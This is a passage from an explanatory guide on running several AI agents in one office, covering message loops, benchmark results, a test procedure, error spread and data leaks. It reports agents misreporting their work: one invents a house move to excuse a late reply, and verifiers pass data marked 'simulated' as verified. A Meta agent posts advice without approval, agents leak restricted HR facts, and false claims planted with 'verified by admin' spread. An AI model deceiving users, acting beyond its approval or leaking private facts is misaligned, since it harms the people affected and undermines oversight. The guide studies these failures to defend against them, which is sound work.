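The specification had only four parts, so in the teams of eight, four agents had no part of it. Those four sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. An office that gives an agent to everyone on a project, including people with little to do on it, might see the same.

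On a longer task, the message count stopped growing with team size. Teams of eight sent 47.0 messages per run and teams of sixteen sent 46.8. The larger teams had switched from messaging individuals to broadcasting to everyone. If each broadcast went to all the other agents, the number of messages delivered rose from about 121 to about 522. In an office where every delivery wakes an agent, the number delivered matters more than the number sent.

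Repeated runs also varied a lot. In the most extreme case, the same setup averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch of ten and 2.0 in another.

### Why a hop limit is not enough

A hop limit is the largest number of times a message or its consequences may be passed on. It works well against two agents that send one reply each, since a limit of ten hops allows at most 11 messages. It works badly when messages fan out. If each message causes two more, ten hops allow

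1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 messages.

If all ten agents in a channel answer every post, each message causes nine more, and the same limit allows about 3.9 billion.

Internet telephony had this flaw. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008), an internet standard also known as RFC 5393, describes how it worked. SIP is a protocol for setting up calls. A server that receives a call request can "fork" it, forwarding it to several addresses so that, for example, a desk phone and a mobile both ring. Each request carries a hop limit, usually 70.

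Suppose two servers have two addresses each, and each address forwards to both addresses on the other server. One request becomes two, then four, then eight. By the time the hop limit stops the forwarding, the servers have handled 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, or more than two billion trillion.

Engineers tried a version of this at a testing event, on servers that limited requests to 20 hops. The servers flooded each other with requests for several hours. Sparks and colleagues estimated that the exchange would have taken almost ten days to finish, and that with a limit of 70 hops it would have taken trillions of years. A few servers crashed, restarted and rejoined the exchange.

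The standard's first remedy was to make servers check for loops before forking a request. In the two-server example, this cuts the total to 14 messages. But this check fails when there are many addresses and each forwards to all of them, because a request can pass through many addresses before it returns to one it has already visited. Ten such addresses can generate 9,864,100 requests even if every server checks for loops. A busy channel of agents has a similar layout.

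The standard therefore limits breadth as well as depth. Each request carries a second number, normally 60, that limits how many branches may be active at once. A server that forks the request in two divides the number between the copies, giving each 30. A request whose number is down to 1 can still go to several addresses, but only one at a time.

When a branch finishes, its share becomes available again, so this limits how many requests are active at once, not the total number. The flood takes longer, which gives people time to notice and step in. Sparks and colleagues also considered a stricter version, in which used shares are never returned. This would have capped the total, but they rejected it because it would have stopped some legitimate calls from reaching everyone they should. Offices have less reason to reject it, since few reminders need to set off dozens of further messages.

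Both limits depend on each request carrying its history. The standard warns that a call can pass into the ordinary telephone network and back, lose its history, and escape every check. The same can happen when an agent reads an email and responds by changing a calendar. Unless the harness copies the count from the email to the calendar entry, the next agent starts counting from zero again.

### The book that cost 23 million dollars

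A loop can also multiply a value while the number of actions stays constant. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

The sellers of the new copies were profnath and bordeebook. Eisen worked out their programs' pricing rules by watching the prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to undercut it slightly. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if somebody ordered one, so it needed a margin over what that copy would cost.

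Each rule makes some sense alone. To see what they do together, multiply the factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by almost 27% a round and doubled about every three rounds. The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when the lab first saw it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Multiplying that price by 1.2684 for ten rounds gives about $23.7 million, the peak it reached on 18 April. The climb from an ordinary price of $134.97 to that peak would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day.

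Each price change caused exactly one other, so R was 1, and a count of actions would have shown two updates a day. Limiting the number of updates would only have slowed the price increase, whereas a maximum price would have stopped it.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, says profnath stepped in, while UPI (2011) reports that Eisen thought an Amazon employee had probably corrected the prices. Anderson found that the price had risen again to $237.19 by 23 April. Resetting it had not stopped it from rising, though somebody may have changed a rule, because the new figure doesn't exactly fit the old factors.

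Personal agents could do the same with estimates. If Ben's agent adds 10% to Chloe's estimate of how long a job will take, and Chloe's agent adds 10% to each figure Ben's agent sends back, the estimate grows by 21% a round. After ten rounds, an estimate of two days has grown to more than thirteen.

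## Testing agents together before they share an office

An office can estimate R from its message logs, but agents that have never worked together have no shared logs. A joint test produces these logs before mistakes can affect real work. In the test, the agents work on invented jobs using copies of their owners' calendars and tickets. The test also catches failures that R doesn't measure, such as agents agreeing on the wrong thing after exchanging very few messages.

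### Why tests of single agents mislead

An agent can read a calendar correctly, write clear messages and still do badly in a group. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favored the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance.

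In an office, many facts are available to only one agent, such as how long Chloe's audit will really take. Testing Chloe's agent alone can show that it has this information, but not whether it will share it after two other agents have settled on Wednesday, or whether they will take it into account.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a game together, 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop", which would be fine if only one agent picked it. In another experiment, agents sharing a system that could handle a limited number of jobs flooded it with programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. This habit might have gone unnoticed with a single agent, but in one run of the experiment the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

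Two agents can do worse than one. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents one feature each to add to the same program, and compared them with a single agent that had to add both. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of the single agent. The paired agents could message each other at any time, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not make them more successful, partly because they failed to do things they had told each other they would do.

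Those models date from 2025, and later ones coordinate better in some ways. In Anthropic's runs with 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to a shared program but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. This pattern would have been hard to predict from tests of each model alone.

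### One professor, one student and 162 messages

Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments come closer to an office, because every agent has its own owner and a private calendar. Chugh and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in two scenarios:

- Several students each want a 30-minute meeting with a Professor Alvarez, whose calendar also holds time for writing grants and revising papers.
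- The professor needs one 30-minute meeting with several teaching assistants, whose courses leave few slots that suit everybody.

The number of students or assistants was one, three, five or seven. In some runs, every agent used GPT-5.4. In the others, the mixed runs, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest used GPT-5.4. Each setting had ten runs. A run succeeded if the agents agreed on the meeting times and kept every earlier commitment in their calendars. The agents had instructions about their goals, calendars and messaging tools, but none about how to talk to each other. A single agent with all the calendars could have solved either scenario.

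At first the agents wrote to each other one to one. With one student, the GPT-5.4 agents booked the meeting in all ten runs, which would be a perfect score on a test that counted only bookings. But they sent an average of 162 messages when a few would have been enough. They kept exchanging pleasantries and acknowledgments after the booking. They also often sent each other their internal reasoning, which gave the other agent more to answer.

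The mixed pairs averaged 19 messages on the same job and succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Changing one of the two models was enough to shorten most of the loops. This fits the fact that an exchange between two agents ends as soon as either one leaves a message unanswered.

The agents failed to fit everybody in more often when there were more students. The GPT-5.4 groups succeeded every time with three students but only 60% of the time with five. The professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order requests arrived and turned down later students, even though moving an earlier booking would have made room.

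### Were the loops cut off?

A reply loop has no condition that ends it, so something outside the conversation may have stopped these loops. Chugh and colleagues mention no time limit or message cap, but their totals look as though there was one. The GPT-5.4 groups averaged 255 messages with three students, 232 with five and 205 with seven. Larger groups had more conversations, which should have produced more messages unless all the conversations shared a fixed amount of time or money.

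The totals also vary suspiciously little. When GPT-5.4 agents tried to arrange a meeting with five assistants, the runs averaged 242 messages, with a standard deviation (how much runs typically differ from the average) of only 18. Five separate conversations, each with the same fixed chance of ending after every message, would have produced a standard deviation of about 107.

This is only indirect evidence, and the agents' behavior may explain some of it. Chugh and colleagues have published the message records, so somebody could check. Until then, it is safest to treat 162 as the number of messages the two agents sent before the run ended. They might have sent more if it had continued.

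### Group meetings and what an agent could remember

The group meeting was harder, and the result depended heavily on the harness. These are the figures for a professor and five assistants:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-5.4 success | GPT-5.4 messages | Mixed success | Mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to one, with a separate memory for each conversation | 30% | 242 | 0% | 126 |
| One to one, with one memory for all conversations | 50% | 237 | 90% | 204 |
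| In a group channel | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

In the first arrangement, the professor's agent answered each assistant without access to what the others had written. The mixed groups failed every run with three or more assistants. Some runs ended in livelock, and others in split bookings, where the professor's agent gave different assistants different times for what should have been one meeting.

The Opus agent failed here partly because it tended to ask everybody when they were free before choosing a time, which was sensible, but then couldn't combine the answers. The GPT-5.4 professor was more likely to propose a time straight away, which worked if the time happened to suit everyone. When it didn't, the agents often failed to find another.

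Giving each agent one memory for all its conversations fixed most of this for the mixed groups. With seven assistants, their success rate rose from 0% to 90%. The models and the task were the same, so a vendor's test of the model could not have revealed the difference. But with five assistants, the mixed groups sent more messages than before. In the one-to-one meetings, the professor's agent also sent updates to students who were not involved, and their agents replied to acknowledge them.

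A group channel cut the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 in the GPT-5.4 groups and 3 to 10 in the mixed groups, because everyone could read the same proposal and the professor's agent no longer had to send it to each assistant separately. The success rate stayed about the same or improved in the GPT-5.4 groups. It tended to fall in the mixed groups, although the drop from 90% to 80% in the table is a difference of one run.

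The remaining trouble came from agents talking over each other. The channel delivered messages to everyone in the same order, but new messages arrived while an agent was writing its reply. In an example from Chugh and colleagues, Alice's agent proposes Tuesday, Bob's accepts, and Cara's asks for Wednesday. Bob's agent answers Cara's, and Alice's concludes that everybody now prefers Wednesday. While Alice's agent is writing to say so, a message arrives in which Cara's has changed its position. Two people who meet in a corridor can similarly both step to the same side, but they can see each other and usually stop after two or three tries.

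In one run with seven assistants, the professor's agent kept asking for availability that an assistant had already given. Chugh and colleagues conclude that groups need shared rules about who may speak and when. Their proposed "social harness" would include such rules.

### An agent that always had an excuse

Chugh and colleagues then replaced one assistant's agent with one that replied promptly but always gave a reason its owner couldn't meet. In the group channel, the GPT-5.4 groups booked a meeting in at most one run out of ten, while the mixed groups did so in three to five, depending on the number of assistants.

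The two kinds of group failed differently. The GPT-5.4 professor often booked a time with the available assistants, then canceled it when the stalling agent objected. The Opus professor often booked nothing and waited for its owner to decide whether to go ahead without the missing assistant. In the runs that succeeded, the agent handled this better by booking a time first and then letting the owner decide whether to postpone.

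Nobody had told the agents how many assistants were enough for a meeting or who could postpone it. In an office, that gap could cause problems even if no one is malicious. An agent instructed to "Protect the time for the audit" could turn down every slot, and the others would have no rule for going ahead without it.

### Idle chatter in teams with one goal

Some of this waste appears even when every agent has the same goal. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents a programming job with 20 parts. All the agents in a team used the same model. In some runs, a program divided up the work beforehand. In the others, the agents chose their own parts and discussed who should do what.

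When the agents decided among themselves who would do what, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of one agent working alone. When the work was divided beforehand, the median team worked at 1.36 times the single agent's speed. The median number of failed software tests was 19 for the teams that organized themselves and 4 for the teams whose work was divided beforehand. Agents overwrote files that a teammate was editing, or started on a part before the parts it depended on were ready. In one run, all three agents claimed the same part in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

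Agents with nothing to do kept sending messages. In one run, 45% of the replies contributed nothing. An idle agent repeatedly offered to help, congratulated a colleague, Dev1, on each finished part, and promised near the end to "stand by and cheer them on". In another run, an agent sent the same message in 13 consecutive rounds, saying it was still blocked. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate inefficiency, so they don't show how common it was. But across all the runs, self-organizing teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked without finishing anything.

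Dividing up the work in advance also had a drawback. If one agent was slow, nobody could take over its part, so the others waited longer for it.

The true results for self-organizing teams were probably worse than the published ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues excluded runs that hit the limit on rounds and retried them up to twice. All 91 retries were for self-organizing teams. Excluding unfinished runs makes some sense when measuring how fast successful teams are, but those runs matter most to someone deciding whether to deploy agents in an office.

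Unlike Ana, Ben and Chloe's agents, the agents in these teams also shared one goal and all saw an up-to-date list of who was doing what. Owners with different priorities and private calendars would presumably make coordination harder.

### What a fixed order of steps can do

The long exchanges in Chugh and colleagues' tests took place in a harness that let agents keep talking. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter harness. Five agents with private calendars had to book a series of meetings, each involving three of them. The agents first discussed each meeting. Agents outside the meeting could then move older appointments that were in the way. Each participant's agent then booked a slot on its own, and the harness checked whether all three had picked the same one. If not, it recorded a failure and went on to the next meeting.

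Seven models booked between 77% and 93% of their meetings this way, and each agent sent three to four messages per booked meeting. The fixed steps may not fully explain the contrast with the 162 in Chugh and colleagues' tests, because the tasks and most of the models also differed. The steps did prevent agents from thanking each other indefinitely, since the harness moved them on.

Smaller models also benefited from structure. In *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five agents looked for a 20-minute slot that suited everybody. When the agents talked freely, four models found one in 1% to 22.5% of cases. When the harness also recorded proposed and rejected slots and led the agents through a search, proposals and a vote, the range rose to 42% to 63.5%. For the weakest model, GPT-5-nano, the messages also more than doubled in total length, so an office would need to decide whether the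 extra bookings were worth the extra text.

Agents can book as many meetings as others do and still produce a worse schedule. In the CalBench tasks where some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both booked about 77% of their meetings. But GPT-5.4 Mini caused about six times as much disruption beyond what the best schedule required. It rarely mentioned its constraints or how disruptive its own appointments would be to move, so the other agents had little information for deciding whose appointment should move. Sending more messages did not reliably improve schedules.

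Zou and colleagues also tried a conventional scheduling program with no language model. It booked every meeting with two messages per participant, but it requires every participant to tell the organizer how inconvenient each slot would be, which people may not want to reveal. Still, an office that mainly wants agents to arrange meetings should probably include ordinary scheduling software in the comparison.

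### A market that worked

Agents for many different people have also made real deals with each other. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and the answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled in a Slack channel without asking their owners for approval.

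The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. The deals' average fairness ratings were close to 4, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Several things made this easier than running an office. The task was narrow. Each deal needed only two agents and was finished once they agreed on a price. If a deal fell through, the buyer could look at more than 500 other items, whereas a group meeting fails if one assistant can't come. One organizer set up all the agents, ran the channel and settled the payments.

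The way agents got their turns may have mattered most. The channel went through the agents at random and let each one post or make an offer. A post gave the other 68 agents no extra turns, so messages could not multiply as they might in an office where agents watch the channel and each post wakes them. This works as a safety measure, although Anthropic doesn't present it as one.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money the company had given them. A pilot like this can show that agents can do this kind of work, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would fail among people who hadn't volunteered, or in work where mistakes do more harm. Anthropic says the lack of human sign-off does not reflect how it thinks people should use agents in the real world. One agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Another explained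 a late reply by inventing a move to a new home. These mistakes were funny in a market for used goods, but an agent that invents reasons for a late report would be a problem.

The comparison between models is stronger evidence because Anthropic assigned them at random. It ran four copies of the market at once and carried out the trades from only one. Two copies used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

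The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. An office therefore can't rely on asking people whether their agents represent them well. If Chloe's agent concedes more often than Ben's, she may find out only if somebody counts the concessions.

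### How to run a joint test

The following procedure draws on what these experiments did well and on what they left out.

1. **Use the harness and settings that the agents will have at work.** This includes their memory, triggers and heartbeats. Connect them to copies of the calendars, channels and tickets, and block messages to outside addresses.
2. **Let each owner write their own instructions.** They should not see the others' first. A single tester who writes all of them will probably make them fit together better than they would in real life.
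3. **Make good slots scarce, but check that there is one.** In Chu and colleagues' most structured setting, success was 52% to 78% when four or five slots would have worked, but 32% to 58% when only two or three would. An empty calendar makes almost any agent look good. To check that the task has a solution, a tester can work one out before filling the rest of the calendars, as Zou and colleagues did. Giving one agent all the information shows whether the task itself is too hard.
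4. **Include jobs that go wrong.** Try one with no solution and one where an agent keeps declining. Offices have both.
5. **Repeat every job.** If agents fail in a tenth of runs, ten runs will all succeed about 35% of the time, so a perfect score in ten runs is weak evidence. Thirty runs will all succeed only about 4% of the time.
6. **Keep the agents running after they finish.** The acknowledgment loops began after the booking. Decide in advance when to stop a run, and report it. If messages are still flowing at that point, the run has failed, and nobody should replace it with a better one. A few runs should last for days, since a loop in another experiment went on for nine.
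7. **Count successes and messages, and record whose plans changed.** Count edits to calendars and tickets too, and how many agents each message reaches.

A tester also has to compare the calendars at the end. In a split booking, every agent may report success and each assistant has a meeting in the calendar, so the mismatched times show up only when the calendars are compared.

### A test for the office of three

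Ana, Ben and Chloe's office can try this with four jobs. The agents keep their usual instructions, and Ben's agent keeps its new permission to book time in the calendar. In every job except the third, the report is due on Wednesday and Ben still needs half an hour with Chloe to get the sales figures.

| Job | Set-up | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tight week | Only two half-hours before the deadline suit both Ben and Chloe | The agents book one of them, and the audit stays where it is |
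| Impossible week | The audit fills Chloe's calendar until Thursday | The agents tell all three owners about the conflict and then leave the date and the calendar alone |
| Finished job | The client has the report, the ticket is closed, and Ana's agent thanks Ben's | Ben's agent sends at most one reply, and nobody answers it |
| Constant excuses | A tester tells Chloe's agent to decline every slot politely | Ana and Ben learn within an hour that they have to decide what to do |

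The impossible week is meant to set off the loop of bookings and date changes shown on the trigger map. If the agents tend to undo each other's changes, this job should reveal it.

Each run lasts four hours, long enough for eight of the heartbeats that wake Ana's agent. At 30 runs per job, there are 120 runs in all. Twelve copies of the office running in parallel would finish them in 40 hours, and nobody has to watch. One additional run of each job should last through a long weekend.

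A run passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- The right thing happened, according to the calendars and the ticket themselves and not the agents' reports.
- The agents made no more than 12 messages and changes in total. Two people could arrange the handover in about four, so this leaves room for a clash or two.
- No agent changed the same date or booking more than twice.
- Nothing happened in the last hour, apart from heartbeats that found nothing to do.

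The office passes a job if at least 28 of its 30 runs pass. Agents that get a job right 95% of the time will reach that mark in about 81% of tests, while agents that get it right 80% of the time will do so in only about 4%. The limit of 12 and the mark of 28 are judgment calls, and an office where mistakes do more harm should be stricter. If any run is still producing messages when its four hours are up, the launch should stop until somebody has found out why, even if the other 29 went well.

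Across the tight weeks, the tester should also count how often each owner had to move something. If it was nearly always Chloe, her agent may have weaker instructions or a weaker model than the others.

If an owner changes an instruction to fix one failed job, all four jobs need to run again. Telling Ana's agent to leave due dates alone might end the loop in the impossible week, but it might also stop the agent from correcting a date that is wrong. The office should repeat the test when somebody joins, when an agent gets a new permission, and when a vendor changes the model. In Chugh and colleagues' one-to-one tests with separate memories, switching one agent to Opus made the exchanges between a professor and a student much shorter but lowered the success rate in meetings with three assistants from 50% to zero.

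## Checking what agents pass on: errors, private facts and borrowed authority

Agents can do harm through the content of their messages even when they send a normal number of them. Suppose Chloe tells her agent that she could perhaps finish the sales figures by Wednesday. Her agent tells Ben's agent that she expects to finish on Wednesday. Ben's agent writes on the ticket that the figures arrive on Wednesday, and Ana's agent promises the client the report for that afternoon. This took two messages and one ticket change, with no loops, but the client now has a promise that no person in the office made.

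### How a guess becomes a fact

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured this kind of drift. They built five simulated company workflows, each designed to test for one kind of failure, and tried ten models in each, for 1,158 runs in all. In one workflow, a finance manager personally leans towards giving a customer an 18% discount, but only a pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. One agent summarizes the transcript of the discussion. Other agents turn the summary into a sales record, a forecast and a draft email, and a sales agent then sends, edits or holds the email.

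The manager's support was tentative, but 94% of the first summaries misstated how firm it was. Only 2% of them misstated whether anyone had decided on the discount, but 29% of the sales records did. The form for those records made this error likely, because its status field offered four values, none of which fitted a manager's personal view, and its notes field allowed only 200 characters. In about a quarter of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

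Later steps stopped many of the errors. False information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and in 60 of those it never reached the customer. The sales agent could hold the email, which was the last chance to catch a mistake. Ana's agent writes to the client directly, so no later step can catch its mistakes.

A guess can also seem better supported as agents pass it on. Ma and colleagues call it false corroboration when several confirmations come from one source but somebody counts them as independent. In their example, three departments approve a purchase after looking at the same dashboard, and the record shows three departments agreeing. They defined this failure but did not test it. It could easily happen with Chloe's figures if her agent later found Wednesday on the ticket and in Ana's message to the client, and treated its own guess as confirmed twice.

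### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modeled how one false claim spreads through a group of agents. Let s be the chance that an agent currently relies on the claim. In the next round,

new s = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × (chance that at least one colleague passes it on)

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, and β is the chance that a colleague who relies on the claim passes it on. If k colleagues rely on it, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − (1 − β)^k. For groups in which all agents read each other, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 fit the experiments best. With these values, one colleague has a 37% chance of passing on the claim, and the chance that at least one of two colleagues does so is 60%, even if both got it from the same source.

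While few agents rely on the claim, it spreads if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. (It is the spectral radius of the matrix that records who reads whom.) If all n agents read each other, ρ is n − 1. With the fitted values, an office of three gets 0.37 × 2 = 0.74, about thirty times δ. To stop the claim from spreading by correction alone, agents would have to drop it about three times in four each round.

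This condition misses an important case, in which an error travels down a line of agents to the last one. If each agent reads only the agent before it, ρ is zero, because ρ is above zero only when the connections include a closed path. Removing every closed path from the trigger map would therefore prevent reply loops but would not stop an error from travelling down the line.

Xie and colleagues tested six common frameworks for building teams of agents by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in one agent's instructions. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some of those teams included a reviewer. How far an error spread depended on where it started. In a LangGraph team, where a supervisor agent directs the others, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7%. An office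 with little time for checks should begin by checking the agents whose messages most others read.

These results are worse than an office should expect from an ordinary slip, because the errors were in the agents' own instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When the researchers put a bare false claim in a message instead, it seldom affected the final result, except in one setting where it did so 47% of the time. They also argue that errors are harder to correct later, but they measured how much false text agents produced before the correction, which would grow with time even if the error stayed as easy to correct.

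### Failures that give no signal

A message that arrives with something missing is harder to spot than a lost one, which often gets noticed because somebody is waiting for it. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two by deliberately damaging messages between agents. The agents worked in teams on 100 tasks, such as using shopping sites, repairing software and doing office jobs in a simulated company. The researchers deleted, delayed or altered messages, removed parts of them, or replaced them with old ones. They ran the teams more than 29,000 times, including undamaged runs for comparison.

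The damage took effect in 15,882 runs of the main experiments, and 80% of those failed. For 8,335 failures, the records were complete enough to show whether anything had signaled trouble when the damage occurred. In 20.7% of them, nothing had. The share depended heavily on the kind of damage:

| What happened to the message | Failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
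| The content was altered | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived instead | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| A handoff of results never arrived | 0% |

In one run, a worker agent's findings reached a verifier agent without three required pieces of evidence. The message was still readable, so the verifier accepted it. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the answer lacked the evidence. The 80% failure rate therefore includes some results that were correct but unsupported.

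The faults in this experiment came from message delivery rather than from the agents' own mistakes. But an agent that leaves a condition out of a summary causes much the same problem, because the recipient gets a message that looks complete but isn't.

Zhou and colleagues also sent the final decision-maker a second copy of the worker's evidence by a separate route. Teams with this route succeeded in 53% of damaged runs, against about 3% for the other two layouts. Most of the gain came from cases where the original handoff was lost or altered. The share of runs that failed without a signal barely changed, at 16.6% with the extra route and 17.6% without it in the closest comparison.

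A better remedy for incomplete messages was to check whether the required evidence was there and reread the original source if it was not. On a set of Reddit tasks, this raised success with incomplete messages from 44% to 78%, the same rate as with undamaged ones. Forwarding another copy of bad evidence does not help, because the copy has the same fault. Rereading also fails if the fault affects every route to the source. Rereading only when something is missing saves time. In runs without damage, it took 13% to 15% fewer web requests than rereading every time, with no loss of success.

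For the report, the required items might be the date, the person who gave it and any conditions. If Ben's agent receives a date without the rest, it should check Chloe's own message or ask Chloe. Ana's agent would probably repeat the same claim if asked.

Agents often have the evidence they need to catch an error and don't use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, the agents either never mentioned the contradiction or acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

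A language model, Claude, classified all of these runs, and no human has checked a sample. The researchers chose only failed runs, so the figures can't show how often agents catch such errors in time. But they suggest that a checking agent should read the original evidence, not just the worker's conclusion. Claude judged that an independent check of this kind would have reached the error in 74% of the runs.

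People also find errors that automatic checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied an AI personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks. People who looked at its output caught roughly 70% of the failures that had raised no alarm. In the failures Wu considers most dangerous, the model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. One assistant is a small sample, but somebody in the office should regularly compare a few finished messages with their sources.

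### Private facts that a colleague's agent reveals

An agent that is allowed to read a file can pass its contents to someone who isn't allowed to see them. Ma and colleagues tested this in another of their workflows. An employee asks an assistant agent an ordinary planning question about a colleague or a piece of work. The assistant can see only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, including facts the employee has no right to see.

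Restricted facts reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. In 21 of the 30 HR runs, the employee received performance ratings and notes that a colleague was on a performance plan or under watch. Pay was not disclosed in any of the 30. Perhaps the models classified pay as private and the ratings as useful background for planning, although the experiment cannot confirm that.

The assistant provided almost no protection, passing on restricted facts 70 of the 73 times the specialist revealed them to it. The specialist had a tool it could use to ask what the employee was allowed to see, but it never asked in any of the 90 runs. The tool's description mentioned only sending a question to the other agent, so the models may not have recognized it as a way to check permissions.

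The researchers deliberately made leaks easy. The specialist was instructed to favor complete answers, had reason to trust the assistant, and had no information about who was asking. The restricted facts were also relevant to the question. The 78% leak rate is therefore evidence that this set-up is dangerous, but it is not an estimate of the leak rate at an average company.

The remedy was to send the employee's verified permissions with the question. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted facts reached the employee, and every run still produced an answer. But an answer needed only one relevant keyword to pass the usefulness test, so some answers may have lost useful detail without failing.

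An office can do the same by having the harness attach the original requester's identity to each question and filter the record before the model reads it. Telling the model to be discreet is a weaker safeguard, because the model still reads the private facts. The filter should take almost no time per question. Most of the work is deciding who may see which facts and keeping that list up to date.

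Filtering can miss facts that reveal something only in combination. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, point out that information can leak even when each model respects its access limits. Suppose one agent is allowed to reveal that somebody in the three-person office is on a performance plan, and another is allowed to reveal that it is neither Ana nor Chloe. Anyone who asks both agents learns that it is Ben. Filters also don't protect a private fact that somebody has already pasted into a shared document.

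### Borrowed authority

An agent writes from its owner's account or in its owner's name, so a colleague may act on its suggestion as if it were the owner's decision. At Meta in March 2026, someone acted on an agent's advice and exposed internal data.

The Information, which had seen an incident report and other internal communications, reported that a Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which summarizes The Information's article, another employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorization could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity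 level.

Meta publicly confirmed less than that. A spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information but said "no user data was mishandled". The spokesperson also stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. An employee told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), so the agent's advice was probably only one cause.

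Several outlets covered the incident, but most of the details come from The Information, so their agreement adds little evidence. Details also changed in retelling. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), a partly AI-generated database entry, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but Meta did not make OpenClaw. The Information had described the tool in the incident as an in-house one similar to OpenClaw.

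The agent could cause trouble without access to the exposed systems, simply by posting advice where somebody with access would follow it. A review of the agent's technical permissions could easily have missed this risk, because writing on a forum looks harmless.

Agents, like people, can defer to authority. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, a reporter wrongly blamed an outside supplier for an outage, and a reviewing agent could check the logs before publishing its conclusion. Of the reviewers, 1.7% publicly blamed the supplier when the reporter was an intern, compared with 20% when the reporter was a vice president with power over the reviewer. Reviewers also opened fewer records when the vice president made the report. A smaller test of 48 runs suggested that the power mattered more than the title, but that difference could be due to chance. When the workflow required an independent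 check of the evidence before publication, the reviewer did not blame the supplier in any of 20 new runs.

Agents can be more likely to pass on a false claim when it appears to have official backing. Xie and colleagues added phrases such as "per company policy" and "verified by admin" to false claims. In five of six frameworks, the share of final results containing the error rose to between 85% and 100%. These were deliberate attacks, but a personal agent could write such a phrase in good faith. If Ana has not objected to Wednesday, her agent might report that she has confirmed it.

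### Labels for source and approval

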